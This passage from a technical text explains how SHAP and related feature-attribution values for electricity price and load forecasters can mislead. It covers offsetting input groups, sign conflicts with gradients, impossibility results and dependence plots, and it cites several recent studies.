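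*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that SAGE can credit an input the model never uses if that input is correlated with one it does use. The same effect gives unused inputs nonzero conditional SHAP values. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this effect and say it may sometimes be desirable. In practice, their software draws stand-in values without regard to the known inputs, which brings the results closer to how the model itself works.

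A high SAGE value is not enough reason to keep an input either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that choosing inputs is a separate decision from dividing credit among them. For example, if actual prices follow the toy forecaster's formula plus some noise, the formula explains a variance of 4.6. SAGE, with stand-in values that fit the known inputs, credits the night load with 1.54, a third of the total. Yet a new model trained on the daytime load alone would explain 4.41, only 4% less, because the daytime load carries most of the same information.

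### Importance and cause

Yesterday's price at 11 pm is the most important single input to the French network, with an average absolute SHAP value of €2.23, but it does not cause tomorrow's prices. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) concludes that Shapley values have no general relationship with causality.

The long right-hand tails in a beeswarm plot of a mortality model show only that the model predicts a higher risk of death for people with extreme measurements. Even the 2018 paper that proposed the plot uses causal language here, saying that extreme measurements "can significantly raise your risk of death". It would take a clinical trial to find out whether treating the measurement would lower anyone's risk.

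### Inputs that cancel out

The importances of the toy forecaster's two inputs, 2.39 and 0.80, add up to 3.19, which overstates how much the two loads together move the forecast. Because the loads are strongly correlated and the model uses them with opposite signs, positive credit for one usually comes with negative credit for the other, and the two partly cancel. Such inputs are called offsetting inputs.

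Pesenti and O'Sullivan's 2025 study proposes a remedy called the SSHAP value, short for "Super SHAP". It is the sum of the SHAP values of a group of inputs in one case:

SSHAP value of group G = Σ φᵢ over the inputs i in G

To get a group's importance, one adds up the SHAP values of its inputs for each case, takes the absolute value of that sum, and averages over cases. If every input belongs to exactly one group, the group sums for each case still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

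In the toy forecaster, the SSHAP value of the pair is 3 × daytime load − night load. Its variance is 9 + 1 − 2 × 3 × 0.9 = 4.6, so its standard deviation is 2.14 and its average absolute value is 0.80 × 2.14 ≈ 1.71. This is nearly half below 3.19, the sum of the two loads' separate importances, because their contributions partly offset each other. In the Nordic market, netting the load forecasts for two successive days cut their importance by more than half.

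The importance of a group can't exceed the sum of its members' importances, and equals it only if the members' SHAP values never have opposite signs in the same case. A group may have low importance even when the model makes heavy use of its members, because their contributions can be large but cancel as long as the usual correlation holds. If the two loads in the toy forecaster became independent, the importance of the pair would rise from 1.71 to 2.52 with no change to the model.

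A group's SSHAP value can also differ from the SHAP value it would get as a single input. For example, a model might multiply three independent inputs, each with an average of 0. When all three equal 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0. The expected product stays at 0 until all three inputs are known, so each input gets 1/3, and a group of two has a SSHAP value of 2/3. If the group counted as one input, it and the remaining input would get 1/2 each. With interactions like this, a group's SSHAP value can depend on how many inputs it is divided into. In a linear model with marginal SHAP values, the two calculations agree.

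### Thirty-nine European price zones

Grouping changes the ranking considerably in Pesenti and O'Sullivan's 2026 study of 39 European bidding zones, the areas that each have a single wholesale price. They trained one network per zone on hourly data from 2023 to 2025. Each network's inputs are the zone's load, its generation by type, the same figures for neighbouring zones, and the gas price. Sicily's network has 20 inputs and the one for Germany and Luxembourg has 122.

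These networks estimate the price in an hour from the load and generation in that same hour. Nobody knows those values when the day-ahead auction takes place, so the networks are not forecasting models. Pesenti and O'Sullivan say this explicitly and use the networks only to study how the market works.

The networks' average error was €12.89 per megawatt-hour on the training data and €15.81 on the test data. Linear regression had a test error of €16.29, so the networks improved on it by only 3%. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees had test errors of €16.20 and €16.51.

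The study's combined model of a single EU price has 364 inputs, which the researchers put into nine groups. The table gives the importance of eight groups in euros per megawatt-hour. The ninth, other renewables, has an importance of only €0.46 before grouping.

| Group | Number of inputs | Sum of separate importances | Importance of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro | 77 | 14.93 | 5.5 to 6.5 |
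| Load | 39 | 11.15 | 5.5 to 6.5 |
| Solar | 34 | 10.09 | 9.42 |
| Wind | 46 | 10.09 | 5.5 to 6.5 |
| Gas-fired generation | 33 | 9.04 | 5.5 to 6.5 |
| Gas price | 1 | 8.11 | 8.11 |
| Nuclear | 13 | 3.73 | 2.11 |
| Other fossil fuels | 70 | 2.81 | 1.42 |

Hydro ranks first and load second when one adds up the separate importances. With SSHAP values, solar ranks first, the gas price second, and load only sixth. Load loses between 42% and 51% of its total because some load inputs raise the predicted price when they are high and others lower it. Solar loses only 7% because nearly all its important inputs lower the predicted price and sunny weather tends to cover large areas at once.

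Nearly all wind inputs also lower the predicted price, but the group still loses more than a third of its total through netting, probably because wind is more local. On a day when it is windy in Spain and calm in Poland, Spanish wind has a negative SHAP value and Polish wind a positive one. The two partly cancel even though more wind lowers the predicted price in both cases. Cancellation can therefore come from differences in the weather as well as from inputs with opposite effects in the model.

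Nuclear plants supplied 24% of the electricity but have an importance of only €2.11, while solar supplied 10% and has the highest importance of any group. Pesenti and O'Sullivan explain that nuclear output is steady and solar output varies a great deal. A large input can have low importance if it hardly varies, so nuclear's importance does not measure what prices would be without nuclear power.

The study's highlights nevertheless include the claim that solar "already plays the most important role in setting electricity prices". The importance values don't justify so strong a claim, for two reasons. First, the size of solar's lead depends partly on the choice of model. Solar and wind had significantly lower SSHAP values in the random forests and boosted trees than in the networks, although the tree models' test errors were within €0.70 of the networks'. Second, some of the inputs are consequences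 of the price. Operators release water from reservoirs when electricity is expensive, so high hydro output goes with high predicted prices, and a reader who mistook importance for cause would conclude that hydropower makes electricity more expensive.

### How the choice of groups shapes the ranking

Which input matters most in the EU model depends on how one combines the SHAP values. The gas price is the most important single input, with an importance equal to that of the next three combined. Hydro leads if one adds up importances by type of input, and solar leads if one first lets positive and negative SHAP values within each type cancel. The gas price leads the single inputs partly because it is one number, while the model divides solar generation among 34 inputs.

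Pesenti and O'Sullivan also group the inputs by zone. On average, a zone's own load and generation account for 21% of the total importance, its neighbours for 61%, and the gas price for 18%. They conclude that neighbours often influence prices more than domestic conditions do. However, the 61% adds up each neighbour's importance separately, and Germany has eleven neighbours. Contributions from different neighbours can offset each other, so putting all the neighbours into one group could only lower their total. Portugal is a cleaner case because Spain is its only neighbour. In the Portuguese network, Spanish inputs have an importance of €24, against €11 for Portuguese inputs.

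Groups work best when they match a question asked beforehand. If an expert expects demand to matter more than wind, all the load inputs belong in one group and all the wind inputs in another. It is also reasonable to divide a group after seeing the results, as Pesenti and O'Sullivan did with the French load forecasts at 5 am, where the signs change. But such a split separates inputs that offset each other, so each part can look more important than the whole group. Reporting the importance before and after the split makes this visible.

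### A top ten from a hundred inputs

The ten rows of a standard beeswarm plot can show only a small part of what a model uses. The German network in the 2025 study has 217 inputs, and the most important one shifts the prediction by an average of only €1.01, while the price has a standard deviation of €15.23. Pesenti and O'Sullivan infer that the network draws on many inputs for its predictions.

When Pesenti and O'Sullivan added up the importance of all the hourly inputs of each type for France, past prices were by far the most important group throughout the day, and the generation forecasts had only medium importance. Counting rows in the French plot would suggest instead that the network relies mainly on generation, because five of the ten rows are generation forecasts for the coming day, while three are past prices and two are load forecasts.

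Dividing one quantity among many inputs is enough to produce this kind of error. Suppose we replace the toy forecaster's daytime load with 24 identical copies, each with a coefficient of 1/8. The predictions stay the same, but each copy has an importance of only 0.10. The night load, at 0.80, moves to the top of the plot, and fifteen of the copies disappear below the tenth row. Hourly prices and loads aren't exact copies, but neighbouring hours are often so similar that training can divide the weight among them in many ways with almost equal accuracy. Retraining the network may therefore change the order of their rows.

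A top-ten list is less misleading when a few inputs account for most of the total importance. In the study of 39 zones, the networks have 46 inputs on average, and about 12 of them account for 80% of the total. Ten rows then summarize the separate inputs fairly, though they still do not show offsetting. Printing the visible rows' share of total importance would show readers how much the list leaves out.

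## Direction: a positive contribution is not a positive effect

A SHAP value is the part of the gap between today's prediction and the average one that is attributed to an input, whereas an effect is how the prediction changes when the input changes. The two often have opposite signs, even in very simple models. People who go back from importance to the signed SHAP values to find out whether an input raises or lowers the forecast may therefore wrongly take a positive value to mean that more of the input would raise it.

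Common descriptions of SHAP make it easy to mistake a positive contribution for a positive effect. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025), a paper on machine learning for communication networks, has a typical one: "positive values increase the prediction, while negative values decrease it". This is true in that SHAP values are added to the average prediction to give the model's prediction. But it does not mean that raising an input with a positive SHAP value would raise the prediction.

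### What each sign compares

In a linear model, the marginal SHAP value of an input is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) and its gradient is βᵢ. The signs agree when the input is above its average and disagree when it is below. In the toy forecaster, a night load one standard deviation below average has a SHAP value of −1 × (−1 − 0) = +1, although its gradient is −1. The contribution is positive because an input that lowers the price is unusually low that day. (Conditional values can change the sign once more, since they also reflect the correlation with the daytime load.)

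Changing the background data can also flip the sign of a SHAP value, as the winter sample did earlier, but it doesn't change the gradient at a given point. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), which studies how people respond to explanations of decisions about them, illustrates this with the model x₁ − x₂², where the inputs are independent, and a person whose x₂ is 4. The gradient with respect to x₂ is −8 there, so raising x₂ slightly lowers the person's score. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the background data, its square averages 13 and the SHAP value of x₂ is −16 + 13 = −3. If the range is 2 to 8, the square averages 28 and the SHAP value is +12. The person and the model are the same in both cases, so the sign of the SHAP value doesn't show whether raising x₂ would raise or lower this person's score.

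One response is to compare a case with another real case instead of an average. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) does this for house prices using pairwise Shapley values. It tests them by counting how often the attributions have the expected direction, with floor area and building grade raising the price and traffic noise lowering it. The pairwise methods matched the expected direction more often than the alternatives for all three inputs.

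A pairwise value is easier to interpret because the reader knows whether the other house is larger or smaller. But the match rate is a doubtful measure of quality, at least for auditing a model. If a model had wrongly learned that noise raises prices, an accurate explanation would have a lower match rate than one that hid the error.

### Temperature and electricity demand

In a linear model, one can still work out the direction from the SHAP value by checking whether the input is above or below its average. That stops working once the response bends. Electricity demand is a familiar case, because people use heating in cold weather and air conditioning in hot weather. Take a forecaster with temperature T in degrees Celsius as its only input:

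load = (T − 18)² / 10

The predicted load is in gigawatts above the minimum, which occurs at 18°. The background data are six days at 0°, 6°, 12°, 18°, 24° and 30°, and their predicted loads average 11.4 gigawatts. Because the model has a single input, the SHAP value is the prediction minus this average. The gradient is (T − 18)/5.

| Temperature | Predicted load | SHAP value | Gradient | Do the signs conflict? |
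|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 32.4 | +21.0 | −3.6 | Yes |
| 6° | 14.4 | +3.0 | −2.4 | Yes |
| 12° | 3.6 | −7.8 | −1.2 | No |
| 18° | 0 | −11.4 | 0 | No, the gradient is zero |
| 24° | 3.6 | −7.8 | +1.2 | Yes |
| 30° | 14.4 | +3.0 | +2.4 | No |

At 6°, the temperature has a SHAP value of +3.0 because load is above average on such a cold day, but warming would lower the load by 2.4 gigawatts per degree. At 24°, the signs are reversed. Load is 7.8 gigawatts below average because the day is mild, but further warming would raise it. The SHAP value and the gradient have opposite signs on three of the six days.

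A careful reader might remember the linear formula and also check whether each temperature is above or below the average of 15°. At 0° and 6°, the SHAP value is positive and the temperature is below average, so the reader would correctly infer a negative effect. At 12°, the SHAP value is negative and the temperature is still below average, so the reader would wrongly infer that warmth raises the load. The same reasoning also gives the wrong direction at 24°, and at 18° it implies a negative effect where the curve is flat. It gives the right direction on only three of the six days.

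Two days equally far above and below 18° have the same SHAP value but opposite gradients, so the signs of the SHAP value and the gradient disagree on one of the two days. If temperatures were spread symmetrically around 18°, the two signs would therefore agree exactly half the time.

### What the colours add

The colours of a beeswarm plot give more information than the sign of the contributions alone. In the toy forecaster's plot, the night load's red dots lie on the left, so high night loads go with negative contributions. A reader can correctly conclude that the model lowers its forecast when the night load is high. But the plot shows only an association between an input's value and its contribution, and whether this association also gives the direction of the effect depends on the model.

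It does in an additive model, which is a sum of separate functions of each input:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₘ(xₘ)

The marginal SHAP value of input i is then gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of gᵢ over the background data. That average is the same for every case, so it drops out when one compares two cases a and b:

φᵢ(a) − φᵢ(b) = gᵢ(aᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ)

The right-hand side is how far the prediction would move if input i changed from its value in b to its value in a and the other inputs stayed the same. So in an additive model, differences between SHAP values are effects, even though single SHAP values are not. If gᵢ always rises, the colours run from blue on the left to red on the right without mixing, and the reader can trust them. Linear models are the simplest example.

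The temperature forecaster is also additive, since it has only one input, but its response changes direction. In its beeswarm plot, the 0° day would be a blue dot far to the right. The days at 6° and 30° would both lie at +3.0, one bluish and the other red. The mild days would lie on the left in shades of purple. When both ends of the colour scale appear on the same side of a row, it suggests that the response changes direction somewhere. But in a cold country with few hot days, hundreds of blue dots can hide the few red ones, and the row will seem to show that warmth always lowers demand.

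Interactions between inputs cause a worse problem, because the colours can be tidy and still give the wrong direction. With two inputs, differentiating the formula for marginal SHAP values gives

slope of φ₁ as x₁ changes = ½ × (gradient of f today) + ½ × (average gradient with x₂ drawn from the background data)

Suppose a model's forecast is x₁ × x₂, where x₂ averages +3 but is −1 today. Raising x₁ by one unit lowers today's prediction by 1 but raises the SHAP value of x₁ by ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1. Among days when x₂ is −1, those with a higher x₁ therefore have lower predictions and higher SHAP values for x₁.

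Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, likewise point out that interactions limit what one can conclude from SHAP values. They recommend publishing each explanation with a card that lists the conclusions the explanation supports. Their card for SHAP values in medical diagnosis includes several SHAP explanations, to show how stable they are, and information on whether the values track the prediction, which they can do only if the model has no strong interactions.

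### Zero credit for an input that matters

An interaction can also reduce an input's contribution to zero. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) build a model with two inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. With one choice of its constant, the model outputs 1 whenever the first input is 1. When the first input is 0, it outputs −0.5 if the second is 0 and 1.5 if the second is 1. The average output is 0.75.

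Suppose both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. The expected output is 0.75 before either input is known, 1 if only the first is known, and 1.25 if only the second is known. Learning the first input therefore raises the expectation by 0.25 when it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 when it comes second. These changes average to zero, so the first input's SHAP value is zero and the second input gets the remaining credit, +0.25. Yet switching the first input to 0 would raise the output to 1.5, while switching the second to 0 would not change it.

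Létoffé and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in regression models whose output can't jump when an input changes slightly, and in infinitely differentiable models. They conclude that the SHAP values are misleading, which is fair if one wants to know what would change this prediction. But the values are correct as contributions, because learning the second input raises the expected output when the first is still unknown. The second input's contribution comes from cases in which the first input is 0, but today the first input isn't 0.

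### An impossibility theorem

All these examples use models chosen to make a point. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, that for a wide range of models, attributions such as SHAP values can do no better than random guessing at revealing how a model behaves near a given case. The theorem has four premises.

1. The attribution method is complete, which is their word for additivity.
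2. The method is linear, so attributions add up when models do. If a model is a sum of one function per input, each input gets the credit for its own function.
3. The class of possible models is moderately rich. It includes functions that behave one way near the case and another way further off, as neural networks easily can.
4. The baseline, here the background data, reaches beyond the neighbourhood that one is asking about. Some background cases have values of the input well away from today's.

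Marginal SHAP values meet the first two premises, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the case. A network trained on several years of data usually meets the other two. A linear regression is exempt because its slopes are the same everywhere.

Suppose someone uses a rule to decide from the attributions whether a small increase in an input would raise the prediction. We can judge the rule by the share of its answers that are correct when the truth is yes, and the share that are correct when the truth is no. Flipping a coin that lands on "yes" 70% of the time gives shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and the two shares add up to 1 for any coin. The theorem states that no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a total above 1.

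The proof builds two models with opposite slopes at today's input but the same SHAP value. Let today's value of the input be 0, and suppose that half of the background cases lie close to 0, evenly on both sides, while the other half lie further away. Near 0, model A rises with a slope of 1 and model B falls with a slope of −1. Both predict 0 today, and both average 0 over the nearby background cases. The functions can take any values further away, so let both average −4 there. Each model then averages −2 overall and has a SHAP value of 0 − (−2) = +2. Any rule that uses only this value gives the same answer for A and B, so it is wrong about one of them. Choosing a different average further away can give both models any other SHAP value.

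The temperature forecaster has the same problem on a small scale. Its SHAP value is +3.0 at both 6° and 30°, but its gradient is −2.4 at 6° and +2.4 at 30°.

The theorem is a worst-case result, and the worst case might be rare. But signs can mislead even in a model as simple as the temperature forecaster's curve, where they conflict on three of the six days. Bilodeau and colleagues also note that researchers had already seen many attribution methods fail in practice.

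Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. This takes little compute for the French price network. Raising each of the 120 inputs slightly, one at a time, on a given day takes 120 extra runs, and each run gives the change in all 24 hourly prices. Estimating the SHAP values by sampling takes two runs per draw for each input. Small changes only show how the model behaves near the original inputs, so larger changes have to be tested separately.

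### From one case to many

The theorem concerns the attributions for a single case. A check on a forecaster usually pools hundreds of cases, which restores some of the missing information. Models A and B have the same SHAP value when the input is 0, but when it is 0.5, A's is +2.5 and B's is +1.5. With enough cases close to today's, their beeswarm plots would differ, and the reader could see that A's response rises and B's falls. Pooling works here because a model with one input is additive, so the difference between its SHAP values at two input values is the effect of changing the input from one to the other.

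Pooling helps less when there are few cases in the region of interest. The French training data may include only a few dozen days of extreme cold, and the network's behaviour on those days may matter most. Pooling also helps less when features interact, because the contributions then mix the response under today's conditions with the response under background conditions, and adding cases doesn't separate the two.

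Günther and colleagues reach a similar view from theory, citing their own 2025 result that attributions for single cases are informative only about sufficiently simple models. For complex models, they find that an explanation tends to be informative if it stays nearly the same throughout a region around the case, which one can check only by explaining neighbouring cases too. Users of a forecasting model could do this by comparing today's SHAP values with those for days of similar load and weather.

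### Inputs with no overall direction

Even a perfect method would have no single direction to report for temperature in the load example. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that an input can be more important than another and still have no overall direction. Their proof uses a model with two independent inputs, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = a(x₁² − 1) + c·x₂

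The first input's SHAP value is a(x₁² − 1), which is rarely zero, so its importance is positive and grows with the size of a. But the best straight line through the predictions has a slope of zero in x₁, because x₁ has a symmetric distribution and the predictions rise equally on both sides of zero. With normally distributed inputs and a = c = 1, the first input has an importance of 0.97 and a slope of 0, while the second has an importance of 0.80 and a slope of 1.

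Kim and colleagues propose printing a direction next to each importance, with a measure of how much to trust it. To build their φ-table, they take the inputs with the highest importance and use them to fit a linear regression to the model's predictions, not the actual outcomes. The table lists each coefficient with a confidence interval and marks the direction as ambiguous if the interval includes zero. It also reports how much of the variation in the predictions the regression reproduces, which they call fidelity, and how stable the coefficients are across resamples of the cases.

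Their first experiment uses artificial data with known answers. Two inputs have straight-line effects. The other six are an input with a symmetric curve, a pair that matter only through their interaction, a correlated stand-in, a redundant mixture of other inputs, and noise. They generated 2,500 cases in each of 100 runs and explained 1,200 of them. The table got the signs of the two straight-line inputs right every time. Of the inputs with the highest importance, 55.6% had no clear direction. The rank correlation between importance and coefficient size was 0.46, and the table wrongly gave a strong direction to inputs without one 7.3% of the time.

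The 55.6% figure reflects the design of the experiment, in which most inputs had no simple direction, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. On seven real datasets with random forests, the average share of ambiguous inputs ranged from zero, for aircraft noise and power-plant output, to 36% for bicycle hire. In a model of Californian house prices, average occupancy ranked second by importance, and a reader who saw only the ranking would probably have guessed a direction for it. But its coefficient was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.07, which includes zero.

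A clear coefficient can mislead too. In the temperature example, the straight line through the six predictions has a slope of −0.6 gigawatts per degree. With many days at each of the six temperatures, the confidence interval would exclude zero and the table would list the direction as negative, which is wrong above 18°. The low fidelity would be a warning, since the line reproduces only 32% of the variation in the predictions.

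Correlated inputs are a further difficulty for price forecasters. Kim and colleagues show that with two inputs whose correlation is ρ, a small error in the data can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ) in the coefficients, even if the regression reproduces the predictions perfectly. This factor is 10 for the toy forecaster's loads and would be 100 for neighbouring hourly loads with a correlation of 0.99. Anyone making a φ-table for the French network would need to group such hours first, or the signs could change from one sample of days to the next.

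### The scale of the output

The sign of a SHAP value can also depend on the scale of the prediction. Suppose a forecaster has one input, and the background data are three days with predicted prices of €20, €40 and €120 per megawatt-hour. The average is €60, so a day with a predicted price of €50 has a SHAP value of −€10. If the forecaster predicts the logarithm of the price instead, the average logarithm corresponds to a price of about €46, so the same day has a positive SHAP value. A change in the input still moves the prediction in the same direction, because the logarithm rises whenever the price does.

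Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often this happens in logistic regression. Logistic regression predicts the probability of an event, and one can explain its output as that probability or as log odds, the logarithm of the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. On the log-odds scale the model is linear, and an input at its average gets a SHAP value of zero. On the probability scale, the same input gets a positive value if the average log odds are above zero. The probability curve flattens as it approaches 1, so uncertainty about the input lowers the expected probability, and learning the input's value raises it.

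For each of several settings, they simulated a million cases with two independent inputs. When the log odds varied little, the sign of a SHAP value almost never differed between the two scales. With moderate variation, it differed in 6.45% of cases if the log odds averaged 0 and in 10.71% if they averaged 1. With very large variation, it differed in about 21%.

A yes-or-no decision based on the same model adds a third scale. With moderate variation and average log odds of 0, SHAP values for the decision differed in sign from those for the probability in 17.5% of cases. Kumar and Chandran therefore advise explaining whichever output people will use. A trader who bids in euros needs SHAP values for the price in euros, even if the network was trained on log prices. An operator who acts only when the model warns of a price spike needs SHAP values for the warning.

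## Shape: dependence plots and lines drawn against the outcome

Experts often expect an input's effect to have a certain shape, such as a price that rises faster with demand once gas plants are needed. A beeswarm plot shows an input's value only as a colour, which makes such a bend hard to see. A dependence plot puts the value on the horizontal axis and the SHAP value on the vertical axis, with one dot per case.

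For the temperature forecaster, the dots lie on the model's parabola, shifted down by the average load of 11.4 gigawatts. A different background sample would shift the curve up or down without changing its shape.

### When the dots trace the input's own curve

The same holds for every input of an additive model, as long as the SHAP values are marginal. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (Mayer, 2022) proves this for boosted trees by comparing the dependence plot with the older partial dependence plot. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction when the input is set to the same value in every case, for each of a range of values. If the model is additive in that input, the two plots are identical apart from a vertical shift.

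Mayer trained two tree ensembles on artificial insurance claims by injured workers. The first was additive, so differences in height on each dependence plot showed how changing that input affected the prediction. Being a woman raised the logarithm of the predicted cost by 0.32, which made the predicted cost about 38% higher. The second ensemble allowed interactions among all inputs except the worker's sex and the date, and only the plots for those two inputs still had no vertical scatter.

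Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove the result for any additive model, however strongly its inputs depend on each other. For conditional values, they also need the inputs to be independent.

In the toy forecaster, the marginal dependence plots are two straight lines with slopes of 3 and −1. Repeating the earlier conditional calculation for any pair of loads gives the night load a SHAP value of

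0.35 × night load + 0.45 × daytime load

which is +0.8 when both loads equal 1. The dots now scatter, because days with the same night load have different daytime loads. On average they rise by about 0.76 per unit of night load. The conditional plot is therefore noisy and rising, although the model's response to the night load is an exact straight line that falls. The gap can be wider still: according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, marginal and conditional values can differ by any factor when two inputs are perfectly correlated.

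### Vertical spread

With marginal SHAP values, dots at the same input value differ in height only because of interactions with other inputs or sampling error in the estimates. One can write any model as a sum of single-input curves, terms for pairs of inputs, terms for triples, and so on. An input's SHAP value is its own curve plus half of each pair term it belongs to, a third of each triple term, and so on. Bordt and von Luxburg derive this equal split, as does *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022).

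If a model multiplies two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with an average of 0, the SHAP value of x₁ is ½ × x₁ × x₂. At x₁ = 2, a case with x₂ = 1 lies at +1 and a case with x₂ = −1 lies at −1. At x₁ = 0 every dot lies at zero, so the plot looks like an X. A smoothed line through the dots would be flat, even though x₁ matters in almost every case. Colouring the dots by x₂ would show that x₂ separates the two arms.

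Günther and colleagues measure the spread by the variance of an input's SHAP values among cases with the same value of that input, averaged over a region. If this variance is at most ε for each of d inputs, some additive model reproduces the predictions in that region with a mean squared error of at most d² × ε. The guarantee is weak for models with many inputs. In the French price network, a standard deviation of €0.10 for each of the 120 inputs would allow a typical error of 120 × 0.10 = €12, while the price has a standard deviation of €16.29. A model with many inputs can therefore contain a good deal of interaction even when every plot shows little spread.

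As in the earlier product model, SHAP values can rise while the prediction falls, even on a tidy plot. Günther and colleagues show this with a model of heart disease. Among 50 similar patients, the SHAP values for age rise with age, but raising the age of the patient in question lowers the predicted risk. When age changes, the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, can change too, and the age plot leaves those changes out. The researchers therefore vary age directly for every patient in the group and draw the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as two lines around the dots. If the lines are far apart, readers cannot infer the effect of age from the plot.

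### Thin data and correlated inputs

The ends of a dependence plot often matter most, but they are based on the fewest cases. In four years of daily data, the highest 1% of an input's values come from about 15 days, which may all belong to one or two cold spells. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a study of the background signal in a Hubble Space Telescope camera, treats obvious scatter or spikes in part of the range as a sign that the relation there is unreliable. Its plots have a shaded band that covers 90% of the SHAP values within a moving window, and any line that fits inside the band counts as compatible with those values.

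The end of a curve can be unreliable even when the dots there show no scatter. In an additive model, the dots form a perfect line even where the model learned that line from a single day. Marginal SHAP values at the extremes also depend on especially unrealistic hybrid inputs.

Correlation between inputs can bend the curve if the model has interactions. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the example f = x + xy, where x and y are normal with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. For a fixed y, the prediction is a straight line in x with a slope of 1 + y. But if only x is known, the expected prediction is x + ρx², a parabola, because the average y at that x is ρx.

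Marginal SHAP values show half of this bend. Their average at each x is x + ½ρ(x² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, the dots fall on average until x reaches about −1.1, then rise. A reader could easily mistake this for a U-shaped response to x, which the model doesn't have in any single case. If x and y were independent, the average would be the straight line x.

### A test with known curves

In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) tested their model, SHAPformer, on artificial data because nobody knows the true curves behind real electricity data. SHAPformer is a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. They hid random groups of inputs from it during training, so it can predict from any subset of the groups without stand-in values for the rest.

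The researchers generated 120,000 samples, each covering two weeks of hourly electricity load. SHAPformer receives the first week's load, plus the calendar, a multiplier and two irrelevant inputs for both weeks, and predicts the second week's load. Because the researchers had written the rule that generates the data, they could apply SHAP to that rule to obtain the true dependence plots. They compared these with SHAPformer's plots for the six most important inputs.

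| Input | True dependence plot | SHAPformer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Load one week earlier | Rising straight line, higher at night than by day | Recovered |
| Hour of the day | Half a sine wave, taller when the multiplier is high | Recovered |
| Day of the week | Values closer to zero at weekends | Recovered |
| Holiday | Raises negative loads and lowers positive ones | Recovered |
| Multiplier | X shape, as when a model multiplies two inputs | Recovered |
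| Month | Sine wave over the year | Much too flat |

The verdicts in the last column come from comparing the plots by eye, since Hertel and colleagues give no error for individual curves. The researchers suggest that SHAPformer underestimated the month's effect because it is small and comparable to the noise. The published rule supports this explanation, because the month changes the load by at most 0.1, and the multiplier halves that on average to 0.05, which equals the standard deviation of the noise.

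The training method may have contributed by giving SHAPformer few samples in which the month was useful. The past week's load already includes the month's effect, so knowing the month should help mainly when all seven past days are hidden. Training hides each day with a probability of one half, so all seven are hidden in only one sample out of 128.

If so, the flat curve correctly shows a model that learned too weak an effect. SHAPformer computes its SHAP values exactly from its own predictions, without sampling. From the plot alone, a reader could not tell whether the month matters little in the data or the model missed most of its effect.

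In the 2026 journal version, Hertel and colleagues report an average error of 0.016 for SHAPformer's individual SHAP values, against 0.049 to 0.063 for three sampling methods applied to an ordinary Transformer. The comparison somewhat favours SHAPformer, because the ground-truth values describe the data and respect the dependencies between inputs, whereas the Transformer may have learned to use its inputs differently. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation of such a model would differ from their ground truth.

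They also applied SHAPformer to German electricity prices from 2020 to 2025. The dependence plot for wind speed fell in roughly a straight line, as they expected, while the plot for the month had no clear pattern. Given the artificial test result, the lack of a pattern is weak evidence that the seasons don't matter.

### Lines drawn against the actual price

A dependence plot needs one number per case for its horizontal axis, but a group of inputs has many. SHAPformer treats all 336 hourly values of an input such as temperature as one group, so Hertel and colleagues used the value at the predicted hour for the axis.

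Pesenti and O'Sullivan avoid this choice in their 2025 study by plotting a group's SSHAP values, the sums of its members' SHAP values, against the actual price. They call the smoothed result an SSHAP line. Its height at price p is a weighted average over all cases t:

line(p) = Σ wₜ × SSHAPₜ / Σ wₜ, with wₜ = exp(−½ × ((p − yₜ) / 5)²)

Here yₜ is the actual price in case t, and 5 is the bandwidth of the Gaussian kernel, the bell-shaped function that sets the weights. A case whose price is €5 away from p gets 61% of the weight of a case exactly at p, and one €10 away gets 14%. In the German network, the line for yesterday's prices reaches about +€11 at €75, which means that yesterday's prices added about €11 to the forecast on average when the actual price was around €75.

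Pesenti and O'Sullivan point out that all the groups' lines should add up to an almost straight line with a slope of 1. For each case, the SSHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. All the lines use the same weights, so at price p they sum to the average prediction for cases with prices near p, minus the overall average prediction. If forecasts match actual prices on average in every price band, this sum is p minus a constant.

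Even a good forecaster rarely meets that condition fully, because unusually high prices are partly unpredictable. If a forecaster's errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts, the slope of the summed lines equals the share of the price variance that the forecaster explains. The French network has a root mean squared error of €5.31 on its training data, which implies a slope of about 0.89. The kernel flattens the lines further, since most cases near an extreme price are closer to the average. For normally distributed prices with the French standard deviation, this multiplies every slope by 16.29² / (16.29² + 5²), or 0.91. A total slope of about 0.8 would therefore not be a concern.

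### The slope of a single line

Pesenti and O'Sullivan do not work out what the slope of one group's line means, so the following calculation is our own. Take a linear model with marginal SHAP values, and suppose that the inputs and the outcome y follow a joint normal distribution. The SHAP value of input i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). For normal variables, the expected value of xᵢ − μᵢ at a given outcome is a straight line in that outcome, with slope cov(xᵢ, y) / var(y). Multiplying by the coefficient gives

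slope of the line for input i = βᵢ × cov(xᵢ, y) / var(y)

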